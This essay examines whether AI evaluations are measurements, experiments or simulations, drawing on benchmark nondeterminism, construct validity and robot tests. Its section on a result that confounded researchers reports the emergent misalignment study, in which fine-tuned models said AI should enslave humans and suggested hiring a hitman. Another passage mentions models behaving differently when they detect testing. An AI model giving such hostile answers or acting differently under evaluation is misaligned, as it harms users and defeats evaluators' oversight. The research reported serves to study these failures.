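Suppose A gets 18 of the 40 eight-digit additions right with a plain prompt, and 38 when the prompt tells it to write out each column. For Harding and Sharadin, A could add eight-digit numbers all along, even though it often failed to do so with the plain prompt. They identify an AI model with its weights and architecture, and treat the prompt as a background condition, like the lighting in a room where an expert examines vases. Voudouris and colleagues would ask the evaluator to say whether the result describes A alone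 or A together with that prompt. A business that will use the plain prompt needs to know the score of 18, while a regulator worried about misuse should pay more attention to the score of 38.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before AI researchers did. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, and not something else, such as vocabulary. Many AI benchmarks give little assurance of this. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that nearly half were meant to measure properties with contested or missing definitions, and that more than a quarter used questions chosen partly for convenience.

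Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what construct validity requires. Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a reasoning test is valid only if reasoning exists in those who take it and differences in reasoning cause differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead asked whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from the scores. On the oldest account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955, a property like reasoning gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other properties. Researchers then check whether test scores fit that network.

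Freiesleben prefers the network account for AI models. He thinks Borsboom's account is too strict, since nobody has found a part of a language model that corresponds to reasoning in general. Messick and Kane's account is less strict, but it gives researchers little help in defining reasoning. Freiesleben suggests starting the network from an established theory of human abilities. Psychologists expect people who reason well to have good working memories too, but do not expect them to be especially good at understanding emotions. If AI models' scores on a reasoning benchmark do not follow this pattern, either the benchmark is bad or the human theory does not fit AI models. He would usually suspect the benchmark first.

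This may be too generous to the human theory. Jo and Wilson mention evidence that a single general factor could lie behind AI models' scores on many tests. If AI models that are better at one thing tend to be better at nearly everything, a reasoning benchmark will correlate with almost any other test, so the correlations will reveal little about what the benchmark measures. Borsboom made a similar complaint about psychology, writing that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size."

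The dispositional account may allow evaluators to keep Borsboom's interest in causes without his strong assumption about what exists inside the AI model. In the addition example, the evaluator changed the amount of carrying, kept the length the same, and showed that carrying causes errors. They did not need to find a part of A that does addition. This approach does not yet work for something as broad as reasoning, for which Freiesleben's network may still be the best way to decide which tasks belong together.

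### Whether a measurement can also be an experiment

People who call evaluations measurements and people who call them experiments may disagree less than it seems. Giordani and Mari follow the international vocabulary of metrology, which defines measurement as a process of "experimentally obtaining" values for a quantity. Metrologists contrast measurement with guessing and prediction, and accept that a measurement can also be experimental.

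Measurement and experiment are even more alike if capabilities are dispositions. To find out how carrying affects A, the evaluator had to run a controlled comparison, as an experimenter would. A thermometer can give a temperature in one reading because earlier scientists did the experiments that showed how to build and calibrate one. Evaluators have no such instrument for most capabilities, so for now they have to do the experiments themselves.

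There is also a dispute about what makes something an experiment. Beisbart and many others require the researcher to intervene on the system. Mikhalevich argues in *Intervention and Experiment* that the deciding factor is control, meaning that the researcher can isolate the thing of interest from other possible explanations. In the nineteenth century, the physician John Snow compared London households with different water supplies and showed that contaminated water was spreading cholera. He had not assigned households to supplies, but a household's supply was unrelated to things like social class, so those could not explain the difference in cholera. Similarly, the physicists who detect gravitational waves cannot make black holes collide, but they use two detectors 3,000 kilometres apart so that they do not mistake a disturbance near one for a wave.

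Mikhalevich thinks that the advantages of intervening are mostly practical. Two researchers who had watched baboons for years wanted to know how the animals would react if a high-ranking baboon submitted to a low-ranking one. This rarely happens, so they played recordings that made it sound as if it had. By Mikhalevich's argument, their evidence would have been equally good if they had waited to see it happen naturally.

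The same could be true of an AI model in use. Suppose two hospital wards use the same AI model to summarise patients' records, but one ward's software gives doses in milligrams and the other's in micrograms. A researcher reads the old summaries and finds wrong doses in 2 per cent of the first ward's and 6 per cent of the second's. The researcher has not intervened, so Beisbart would not call this an experiment. Mikhalevich could, if the wards are alike in everything else that affects the error rate.

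Mikhalevich allows that work with models and simulations can also be experimental, so this definition does not separate evaluations from simulations. The difference that Giere and Boge identified remains, because the AI model produces the data in an evaluation, while a star does not produce the data in a simulation of it.

Control is still a more useful standard than intervention for judging evaluations, because anyone who types a question to an AI model intervenes on it. The evaluator's single run of the 200 science questions measured the model's accuracy on that list. But the questions differed in subject, length, wording and number of steps all at once, so the evaluator cannot tell what caused the 60 failures. The run is therefore a poor experiment on the model's capability in science, and by Voudouris and colleagues' standard it does not measure that capability either.

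The evaluator can learn more from the same replies by sorting the questions. Suppose 100 questions need one step of reasoning and 100 need several, and the AI model got 85 of the first group right and 55 of the second. This suggests that extra steps make questions harder for the model, but the gap could also be due to topic if most of the multi-step questions were about physics. To find out, the evaluator could write new pairs of questions on the same topic and of similar length, with one question in each pair needing a single step and the other needing several.

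## Whether the result is already contained in the set-up

Suppose the evaluator writes those new pairs of questions and runs the AI model on them with greedy decoding. In principle, the weights and the wording of each question determine the reply, so in a sense the set-up already contained every result before the evaluator ran the model. Beisbart raises a similar objection to the view that a simulation is an experiment on the system it represents. He finds it the most interesting of his objections to that view because it bears directly on what people can learn from simulations.

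### The over-control argument

He starts from an image of Kant's, in which an experimenter is like a judge who makes witnesses answer questions. The judge decides what to ask, but the witness has to supply the answer. If the question already settles the answer, the judge learns nothing from the witness. Beisbart calls a study over-controlled when the assumptions a researcher needs in order to run it imply its result. His argument goes roughly as follows:

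1. An experimenter wants to learn how a system reacts to an intervention.
2. If the assumptions behind a study already imply its result, the system has no chance to react.
3. Therefore, an experiment cannot be over-controlled.
4. The assumptions behind a simulation, which are its starting values and its rules, imply its output.
5. Therefore, a simulation is not an experiment on its target.

His example is the Michelson–Morley experiment. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the two halves along paths at right angles and brought them together again, which produced a pattern of light and dark bands. Each path was about 20 million wavelengths long. If the earth moves through an ether at speed v, and c is the speed of light, turning the apparatus should shift the pattern by this many bands:

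shift = 2 × 20,000,000 × (v/c)²

The earth orbits the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so Michelson and Morley expected a shift of 0.4 of an interference band. They found less than a twentieth of that. Nothing in the design of their apparatus implied this result.

Anyone simulating the experiment has to choose a value for v. Entering 30 kilometres per second gives a shift of 0.4 and zero gives no shift, but neither run shows which value is right. So a simulation cannot refute its own assumptions. Beisbart describes a cosmologist who finds that a simulated universe doesn't match the real one and concludes that a starting assumption was wrong. The simulation showed what the assumption implied, but the cosmologist needed observations of the real universe to refute it. A simulation cannot refute someone else's theory either, unless there are independent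 reasons to trust the simulation.

None of this requires an experiment's outcome to be a matter of chance. The laws of nature may allow only one outcome once the apparatus is in place. Over-control is a logical relation between what the researcher assumes and what the study finds, not a causal relation between the apparatus and what happens in it.

One might object that scientists often can't see how a simulation's output follows from its assumptions, which is why they run it. Beisbart replies that they trust the output only because they trust the assumptions and believe that the output follows from them.

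### Whether an evaluation is over-controlled

An evaluation with greedy decoding looks like a clear case of over-control. On the calculation view, the weights, the code, the 200 science questions and the answer key are premises that imply the score of 140. The evaluator can't foresee the score, but on Beisbart's view this doesn't rule out over-control, since scientists often can't foresee the output of a simulation either.

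However, Beisbart's defence of ordinary experiments helps the evaluator. Physicists believe that the Navier–Stokes equations completely describe how certain fluids flow, but often they cannot solve them, so they may set up a real flow and watch it. The equations and the starting conditions imply what will happen, so this experiment also looks over-controlled. Beisbart answers that only the assumptions a study needs count towards over-control, and that a physicist could run the same experiment without knowing the equations.

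An evaluator who tests an AI model through a company's remote service is in the same position as a physicist who doesn't know the equations, because the evaluator doesn't know the model's weights and doesn't need to. The evaluator has to assume that the service is running the model the company named, that the questions arrive intact and that the answer key is right, but these assumptions don't imply that the model will answer B to question 17.

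People who download a model's weights can run the whole evaluation without looking at a single number in the file, and looking would hardly help them. Similarly, a chemist can test whether an unlabelled liquid burns without assuming anything about what is in the bottle, even though the contents determine the result.

A critic could reply that the same defense applies to simulations, since a scientist can run a downloaded climate program without reading the code and so without knowing the rules that produce the output. But to conclude anything about the climate, the scientist has to assume, perhaps on the programmers' word, that those rules describe it. The evaluator doesn't have to assume that the weights describe the AI model being tested, because they are part of it.

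An evaluation of an AI model, like an experiment on a fluid, can contradict what people believe about the system being studied. If a developer claimed that the AI model would get at least 160 of the 200 questions right, the score of 140 refutes the claim. The critic's best reply is that a fluid could turn out not to obey the Navier–Stokes equations, whereas an AI model cannot disobey its own weights. If the computer works properly, nature seems to have no further influence on the result. But the equations are a human theory of the fluid, which may be false, so they are the wrong thing to compare with the weights. The weights are more like whatever laws the fluid really follows, and no fluid can disobey those.

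A defender of the calculation view still has an answer, because calculations can refute claims too. Euler conjectured that no fewer than five fifth powers could add up to another fifth power. In 1966 two mathematicians used a computer to find four that do:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Beisbart grants in a note that simulations may refute purely mathematical theories in this way, but he sets such cases aside. If the evaluator defines the AI model as a mathematical function, the evaluation is over-controlled, and a developer whose claim it refutes is in the same position as Euler.

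But few evaluators define what they are testing this way. They pick out a service or a file by its name, as a biologist picks out a strain of bacteria, and then find out what it does. The weights are part of the set-up but not among the evaluator's assumptions, so the over-control argument does not rule out these evaluations as experiments. Beisbart worries that the idea of the assumptions needed to run a study may not be stable enough for his argument. Evaluations give some support to this worry, since the same run can be over-controlled or not depending on how the evaluator describes the object being tested.

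### Why the same question can get different replies

In practice, greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same question. Evaluators usually select it by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly an AI model chooses its words, to zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which researchers asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

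The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A server usually processes requests from many users in batches. The size of a batch can affect the order in which the chips add numbers, so a user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab explains that a server given exactly the same set of requests will produce the same replies, which counts against the common earlier view that the variation came from chips finishing their parallel work in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise says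 that a calculation can repeat exactly for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in.

These tiny differences matter when two possible next words are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the AI model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, so it chose "know". In another, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so it chose "have". A single changed word can then change the rest of the reply.

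Such changes are rare at any one token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, examined 32,640 next-token choices by a small AI model. Processing the texts in batches of 32 instead of one at a time changed 62 of the choices (0.19 per cent), all of them near-ties. Processing the texts one at a time again changed none.

If the same rate applied to the evaluator's 200 science questions, each answered with a single letter, an average of about 0.4 answers would change. But if each token in a 1,000-token reply independently had a 0.19 per cent chance of changing, the probability of at least one change would be 1 − 0.9981¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 85 per cent. This helps to explain why AI models that reason at length before answering vary so much more.

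Yuan and colleagues tested four AI models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or a little under three of the contest's 30 questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, its standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the standard deviation fell to zero on the contest and 0.12 points on the larger set.

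AI agents, which work through a task in many steps with software tools, have even more opportunities to diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three AI models with two scaffolds on 500 programming tasks, ten times for each combination of settings. At temperature zero, one agent solved between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent of the tasks across runs. Some of this variation may come from the tools and their timing rather than the AI model. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two runs of the same AI model on 980 web development tasks, also at temperature zero. Between the two runs, 113 tasks (11.5 per cent) changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the overall score can stay almost the same while many individual results change.

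### Whether the variation matters

This variation does not exempt evaluations from the over-control argument. The weights and the question alone do not imply the reply, but premises that also include the batch, the chips and the software do. Simulations run on similar hardware and can vary for similar reasons, so the variation cannot be what distinguishes evaluations from simulations.

Thinking Machines Lab also rewrote the software so that the batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, and then got 1,000 identical replies. If variation in the replies were what made the first 1,000 runs an experiment, the next 1,000 would not be one, even though the researchers were asking the same question for the same reason. Laboratories also reduce variation, for example by controlling temperature more precisely, and their work is still experimental.

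Beisbart would probably regard most of the variation as noise. He argues that scientists who use random numbers in a simulation usually make sure the fluctuations are too small to affect anything they care about, so the assumptions still imply the part of the result that matters. That is true of a variation of 0.4 of a letter in 200, but not of a 5-point spread between runs when someone is comparing two agents whose scores differ by 3 points.

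The variation does slightly strengthen the case that an evaluator who uses a remote service is running an experiment. Thinking Machines Lab points out that, for any one user, other people's requests are an unpredictable property of the system rather than an input. The evaluator doesn't know how busy the server will be, or even the probability of each batch size, and Beisbart and Norton allowed that a study of a device with unknown probabilities could be a real experiment. But the evaluator already had a case without the variation, because they wouldn't know the weights even if the server were perfectly repeatable.

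The variation matters more for deciding what the object is. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes AI models as "fundamentally stochastic systems", whereas Thinking Machines Lab says that the server can be called deterministic. Both can be right, because the first describes the service as people encounter it and the second describes the server together with all its requests. A hospital that buys the service will get the variation too, so for the hospital it is part of the object. A researcher comparing two sets of weights should treat it as noise and average over several runs, as Bjarnason and colleagues recommend.

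### Surprise and confoundment

Beisbart developed his argument partly from the work of Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics. Morgan's *Experiments versus models* (2005) compares laboratory experiments with the mathematical models that economists build. Both can surprise the people who use them, she argues, but only an experiment can confound them, by giving a result that existing theory cannot explain. Even when a mathematical model behaves unexpectedly, the economist can in principle trace the behaviour back to what went into the model. Beisbart extended this point to computer simulations.

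One of her examples is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. Chamberlin gave each student a card showing the most they could pay as a buyer or the least they could accept as a seller. A buyer with a limit of 30 and a seller with a limit of 20 could agree on any price in between. The students made more sales, at a lower average price, than standard theory predicted. Chamberlin began to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium.

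This could happen only because the rules left the students some freedom. If Chamberlin had made them trade at the predicted price, the experiment would have agreed with the theory without testing it. Morgan calls this danger over-taming. She also says that experimenters who get a strange result first suspect that their design produced it, and try to make it go away. If it persists through many repetitions and changes of design, they accept it as a real phenomenon and try to explain it.

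Surprise is an awkward basis for a theory of experiments because it depends on the observer. A beginner may be surprised by a result that an expert could have predicted. The philosopher Adrian Currie tries to avoid this problem in *The argument from surprise* (2017). For Currie, an investigation can be productively surprising if its results can conflict with expectations that rest on what people know, and if those expectations matter for a wide range of subjects. He thinks this can happen in experiments, typically when researchers make new observations, and also in simulations, typically when they bring together things they already knew and discover what follows.

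### Predicting scores before a run

A score can only be surprising if someone had an expectation about it. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5 could predict the scores of two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 received a description of each benchmark and of how researchers had run it, but no questions or results. On 1,523 scores from papers that appeared after GPT-5's training data ended, its predictions were off by 14.8 points out of 100 on average. Guessing the overall average every time would have given an average error of 23.0 points.

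Seven PhD students in the field also made 20 predictions each. They were off by 19.6 points on average, not much better than the 21.7 points from always guessing the average of that smaller set. GPT-5 was better at judging which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder, especially when the difference was large.

So if GPT-5 had predicted 70 per cent for the science questions, a score of 55 or 85 should not have astonished anyone. Errors of this size show that people and AI models often can't predict a score from a description of the test, but scientists often can't predict the output of a simulation either. By Morgan's standard, a wrong forecast is at most a surprise. By Currie's standard, it is usually not very important either, since a guess about one benchmark rests on little knowledge and affects few other beliefs.

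Bjarnason and colleagues report a more interesting surprise. In their tests, setting the temperature to zero, so that the AI model no longer picks words at random, never reduced the variation in an agent's scores from run to run and sometimes increased it. This conflicts with the common assumption that evaluations run at temperature zero give more consistent scores, but it does not confound anyone, because batching, rounding and the agent's tools are known causes of such variation.

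### A result that confounded researchers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming tasks, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The researchers expected the model to learn only this narrow habit. It did write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, but it also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. These included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion to a user tired of her husband that she could hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with none before the training. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

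Unlike in an ordinary capability evaluation, Betley and colleagues changed the AI model's weights before testing it, and they measured how it tended to behave instead of what it could do. The study is still a good test of Morgan's claim, because it consisted entirely of running programs on computers.

As controls, the researchers also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Neither had the same effect. This suggests that the flawed code alone was not the cause, and that it mattered whether the AI model appeared to be deceiving the user.

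The effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, then persisted in the way Morgan describes. Betley and colleagues got a similar effect by training GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers, with examples that often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Other researchers found it after training on bad medical advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the AI model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The effect is now hard to dismiss as an accident of one design.

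The result also meets Currie's standard, because it conflicted with an expectation that matters well beyond programming. Many companies train AI models further for narrow jobs and rely on that training not to change how the models behave elsewhere.

Researchers have since begun to explain the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that an AI model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. Whether a result confounds people can therefore change as researchers explain it. In 2026, Betley and colleagues still considered many aspects of the effect unresolved.

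Morgan's distinction classifies this result in two different ways. The result confounded the researchers because existing theory could not explain it. But by her other test it was only a surprise, because someone with the weights and the questions could in principle trace every answer through the arithmetic. Simulations can raise the same difficulty. Fermi, Pasta and Ulam found that the energy in their simulated springs returned to where it had started. They could in principle trace every step, but physicists took about ten years to explain why this happened.

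So it is doubtful that only experiments can confound people, but Morgan's point about what goes into a model is still useful. Fermi and his colleagues chose the equations for their springs and learned something unexpected about those equations. With GPT-4o, the researchers chose the training examples, but the training process set the weights that made the model recommend a hitman. They learned how an existing system reacts to a certain kind of training, which is the sort of thing people do experiments to find out.

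Her warning about over-taming also applies to evaluations. If the researchers had tested GPT-4o only on programming, they would have found only the insecure code they expected. They discovered the wider effect because they also asked open-ended questions, such as what the AI model would do as ruler of the world. An evaluator who accepts only the letters A to D leaves an AI model much less freedom, and will never find out that the model would have refused to answer a question or pointed out that all four options were wrong.

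## Whether the tested system stands for the one in use

Evaluators observe an AI model only during the test, however much freedom they give it, but the hospital wants to know what the model will do later, on the hospital's own wards, with its own doctors and records. Scientists who simulate a storm or grow bacteria in a flask also have to draw conclusions about real storms or about bacteria outside the flask. Some philosophers think that experimenters are in a better position to draw such conclusions than people who run simulations, because of what the objects they experiment on are made of.

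### The materiality argument

In 2002 Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, argued that the object of an experiment has a "deep, material" correspondence to its target, while the object of a simulation has only an "abstract, formal" one. Morgan defended much the same view, which Parke calls the materiality thesis, in 2003 and 2005.

Chamberlin's classroom market shows why the view is attractive. His students were people, like ordinary buyers and sellers, so they brought with them whatever impatience or dislike of a bad bargain people have. Chamberlin didn't need to know about these traits in advance, whereas an economist who simulates a market has to write each one into the program. The simulated prices may rise and fall as real ones do, but the match is only in form, because the simulation contains no people.

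Morgan thought we are more justified in learning about the world from an experiment because its object is "made of the same stuff as the real world". She thought this made the inference "possible if not easy", but not automatic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conventional view ranked simulations below experiments partly because simulations lacked materiality.

Wendy Parker, who regards a running computer as a material object too, replied that the inference depends on whether the object resembles the target in the respects relevant to the question, not on whether the two share a material. Those respects can be formal as well as material. For example, a tank of moist air in a laboratory is made of the same stuff as the atmosphere, but a computer simulation is much better for forecasting whether it will rain tomorrow.

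What counts as the same stuff is also unclear. Parke points out that almost every experiment in biology would qualify at the most fundamental level, because all living things consist of carbon and a few other elements.

Experimenters therefore need an argument for external validity even when they work with the right material. Lenski's bacteria reproduce asexually, for example, while many of the animals in the fossil record reproduced sexually. The researchers who drew conclusions about the fossils from the bacteria argued that this difference stops mattering when a population has used up its existing variation in fitness and useful mutations are so rare that they occur one at a time. Anyone who doubts the conclusion about fossils would need to check whether those conditions held, which they can't learn from what bacteria are made of.

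Parke still sees some truth in the materiality thesis. When scientists know little about a target, they often do best to study a sample of it or something physically similar. Nobody yet understands the human body well enough to simulate how it will react to a new combination of drugs, so tests on mice deserve more trust than a simulation, and tests on human volunteers deserve more still.

### Identical weights in different systems

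An AI model does not fit neatly into Guala's division. If the hospital runs the version that the evaluator tested, the two copies have identical weights. This match is formal, because the copies may run on different chips, but it is much closer than the material match between a student and a stockbroker.

Having the same numbers in both copies of the AI model also gives the evaluator the advantage Chamberlin had. Training may have left the model with odd behaviors that nobody has discovered, and both copies have them. Guala and Morgan attributed this benefit to shared material, but here it comes from shared numbers. This supports Parker, since the relevant similarity for an AI model is mostly one of form.

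A model can behave differently in use than in testing, even if its weights are identical. Similarly, a drug may work less well outside a trial even when the tablets are chemically identical, because ordinary patients are older, take other medicines or forget doses. An AI model's results depend on its scaffold, its tools and its effort setting, which controls how long it works on a problem before answering. They also depend on the people who use it and the situations it encounters. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

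Work with robots gives some idea of how much the scaffold can matter. Researchers at Anthropic found that AI models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded 90 per cent of the time on the harder of two tests when it chose movements by looking through the robot's cameras, but only 25 per cent of the time on the easier test when it chose from a list of ready-made movements by their written descriptions.

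A smaller change can matter too. 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, reports that GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 66.3 per cent when it controlled robots directly and 74.8 per cent with the support of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a factory manager read only the higher figure and then bought the model without Codex, the weights would be the same as those tested, but the figure would not apply to the system in use.

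Evaluators can remove some of these differences. A scaffold is software and an effort setting is a menu choice, so an evaluator who knows what the hospital plans to use can copy both exactly. Evaluators can't copy the doctors or patients, but they can bring in some real doctors or simulate them, for instance by having a second AI model play a doctor with a question. The simulated doctor may always mention that the patient takes blood thinners, while a tired real one sometimes forgets. If so, the AI model will look safer in the test than it is on the ward, even though its weights, scaffold and settings are the same.

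### Part experiment, part simulation

In her 2003 essay, Morgan used the term "hybrids" for studies that mix the two methods. Her main examples were studies of bone strength. In one, researchers cut a cow's hip bone into very thin slices, photographed each slice and assembled the pictures into a three-dimensional image. A computer then calculated how the bone in the image would respond to a force. In another, the researchers started with an invented bone made of a grid of struts, and varied the thickness of the struts to make it resemble real bone.

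Nobody squeezed a real bone in either study. But the image preserved the peculiarities of one actual bone, including any the researchers hadn't noticed, while the grid had only the features they gave it. Morgan therefore placed the study of the real bone's image nearer to an ordinary experiment. She examined studies part by part to see how much of each part came from the world and how much from a model.

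The same approach works for evaluations, though the real and simulated parts are usually swapped. Morgan's researchers applied simulated forces to a digital image of a real bone, whereas evaluators often put a real AI model in simulated surroundings. A digital copy of an AI model is also real in a way that the image was not, because it can do everything the original can, including the tasks being tested, while the image could not support a cow's weight.

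The mixture varies widely across four kinds of test. The simplest is a fixed set of questions, like the evaluator's 200 on science. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot. Google DeepMind tried its robot-control AI model on working car production lines (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave AI models to beginners in a real laboratory.

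| Test | What is real | What is simulated or stands in for something else | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed science questions | The AI model and its replies | Written questions stand in for users' requests | 140 of 200 correct |
| Artificial Analysis: simulated humanoid | The AI model, its scaffold and the code it writes | The robot, the rooms, the objects and the laws of motion | At best, 61 of 100 attempts |
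| Google DeepMind: car factories | The AI models, the robot, the parts and the production lines | A proof of concept stands in for routine work | 96 per cent success |
| Hong and colleagues: biology laboratory | The AI models, the people, the equipment and the cells | Paid volunteers doing separate tasks stand in for someone pursuing a whole project alone | 5.2 per cent finished with AI models, 6.6 per cent without |

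The 61 and the 96 in the table come from different AI models controlling different robots. One figure is an average over ten varied tasks, and the other is for a single repetitive task. The 35-point gap therefore does not show that robots do better in factories than in simulations, or measure how far a simulation departs from reality.

### Questions in place of users

The materiality argument doesn't apply if the evaluator claims only that the AI model gets 140 of these 200 questions right. It applies when someone reads the score as a measure of how much the AI model would help a person, because each question then stands in for something a user might ask.

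Hong and colleagues explain why a benchmark may be a poor substitute for real use. Experts write the questions in many biology benchmarks and use technical terms, yet people often treat the scores as predictions of how useful an AI model would be to a beginner. A benchmark question might state the cell type, the growth medium and the number of days since the cells were thawed, while a beginner is more likely to write that the cells look strange. Beginners may also fail to recognise a wrong answer or not know what to ask next, and benchmarks test neither.

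The old objection to simulation applies here in a mild form. The test question shares some of its content with a real request, but a different kind of person wrote it in a different situation. Evaluators can reduce this difference without building a laboratory, by collecting questions that beginners have actually asked.

### A real AI model with a simulated robot

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, calls its robot test "the simplest experiment we have designed" for finding out whether language models can control a humanoid robot. The simulated robot is a copy of the Unitree G1, with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Its tasks include playing a tune on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants.

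For each task, the AI model gets five practice attempts, each in a different scene, and may keep only the notes and code it has written. It then makes ten scored attempts in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each with a fresh copy of its files. This design guards against a model succeeding just by memorizing one room.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra's success varied widely by task. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at the piano, at an abacus and at fitting parts onto a cart from a conveyor, but in only 31 of 70 attempts (44 per cent) at the other seven tasks. The AI models got a total of only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

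The test meets Beisbart's three conditions as a study of how AI models control this simulated robot. But few people care about a robot that exists only in a computer. If the target is an AI model controlling a physical robot, the test simulates the robot part of that target, and the objections to simulation apply to that part.

In one simulated task, a robot must pour a kettle of water through a coffee dripper, getting at least 150 millilitres through and spilling no more than 5 per cent. The simulation's programmers decided how the water flows, so the water is over-controlled in Beisbart's terms, but the AI model is not, because the testers assumed nothing about what it would do with the kettle. Unlike the evaluator with the science questions, the testers have to ask whether a simulation model fits its target.

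A poor fit could make the score too high or too low. If the simulated dishes are easier to grip than real ones, an AI model that loads the simulated rack may drop plates in a kitchen. Differences in timing can also distort the score. Toropov had to adjust for the delay while GPT-6 Astra worked out its next movement. A real kettle would keep pouring during that delay, so a simulator that pauses for it doesn't test whether the AI model can cope with it.

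The laundry result shows that a failure can be hard to interpret. Cloth is hard for robots to handle and also hard to simulate. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which the robotics company XDOF had AI models control physical two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

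So an AI model that could not load simulated laundry could unfold a real shirt, which is a reason not to conclude from the zero that the model cannot handle cloth. This does not prove that the simulation was at fault, because the tasks were different and XDOF's robots do not have to balance on two legs. For the same reasons, the 41.2 per cent cannot be used to correct the 61.

To find out how good the simulation is, someone would have to run the same tasks on a physical G1. Suppose that one AI model puts the box on the shelf in 80 per cent of simulated attempts and 60 per cent of real ones, while another succeeds in 50 per cent of simulated attempts and 35 per cent of real ones. The simulation overstates both success rates but ranks the models correctly. A buyer could use it to choose between the two models, but not to predict how often either would fail in practice. Artificial Analysis has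 also tested AI models on physical robot arms in its laboratory, but those tests do not involve walking.

### A real robot on a real production line

Hardly any of Google DeepMind's factory demonstration was simulated. According to another Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), it took place on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bulk containers into other containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the robot's arms and hands.

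The test meets nearly everything Guala and Morgan ask of an experiment. The robot handled real brackets, so it would have dropped some if the programmers had been wrong about friction. For a claim about this robot doing this job on these lines, the system tested is very nearly the system the claim is about.

Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was moving. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, it scored 96 per cent, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to almost 100 per cent. If it succeeded in 480 of 500, the plausible range is only about 94 to 98 per cent. Line speed matters too, because four failures in every hundred might be trivial on a slow line where a worker can step in but expensive on a fast one. A simulated test with published numbers can therefore be better evidence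 for its own modest claim than a real test without them.

The step from laboratory to factory is another inference from object to target, and here someone has checked it. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. Comparing performance before and after the move is the right check, but Cardenas, whose company makes the robot, gave no figure for the drop.

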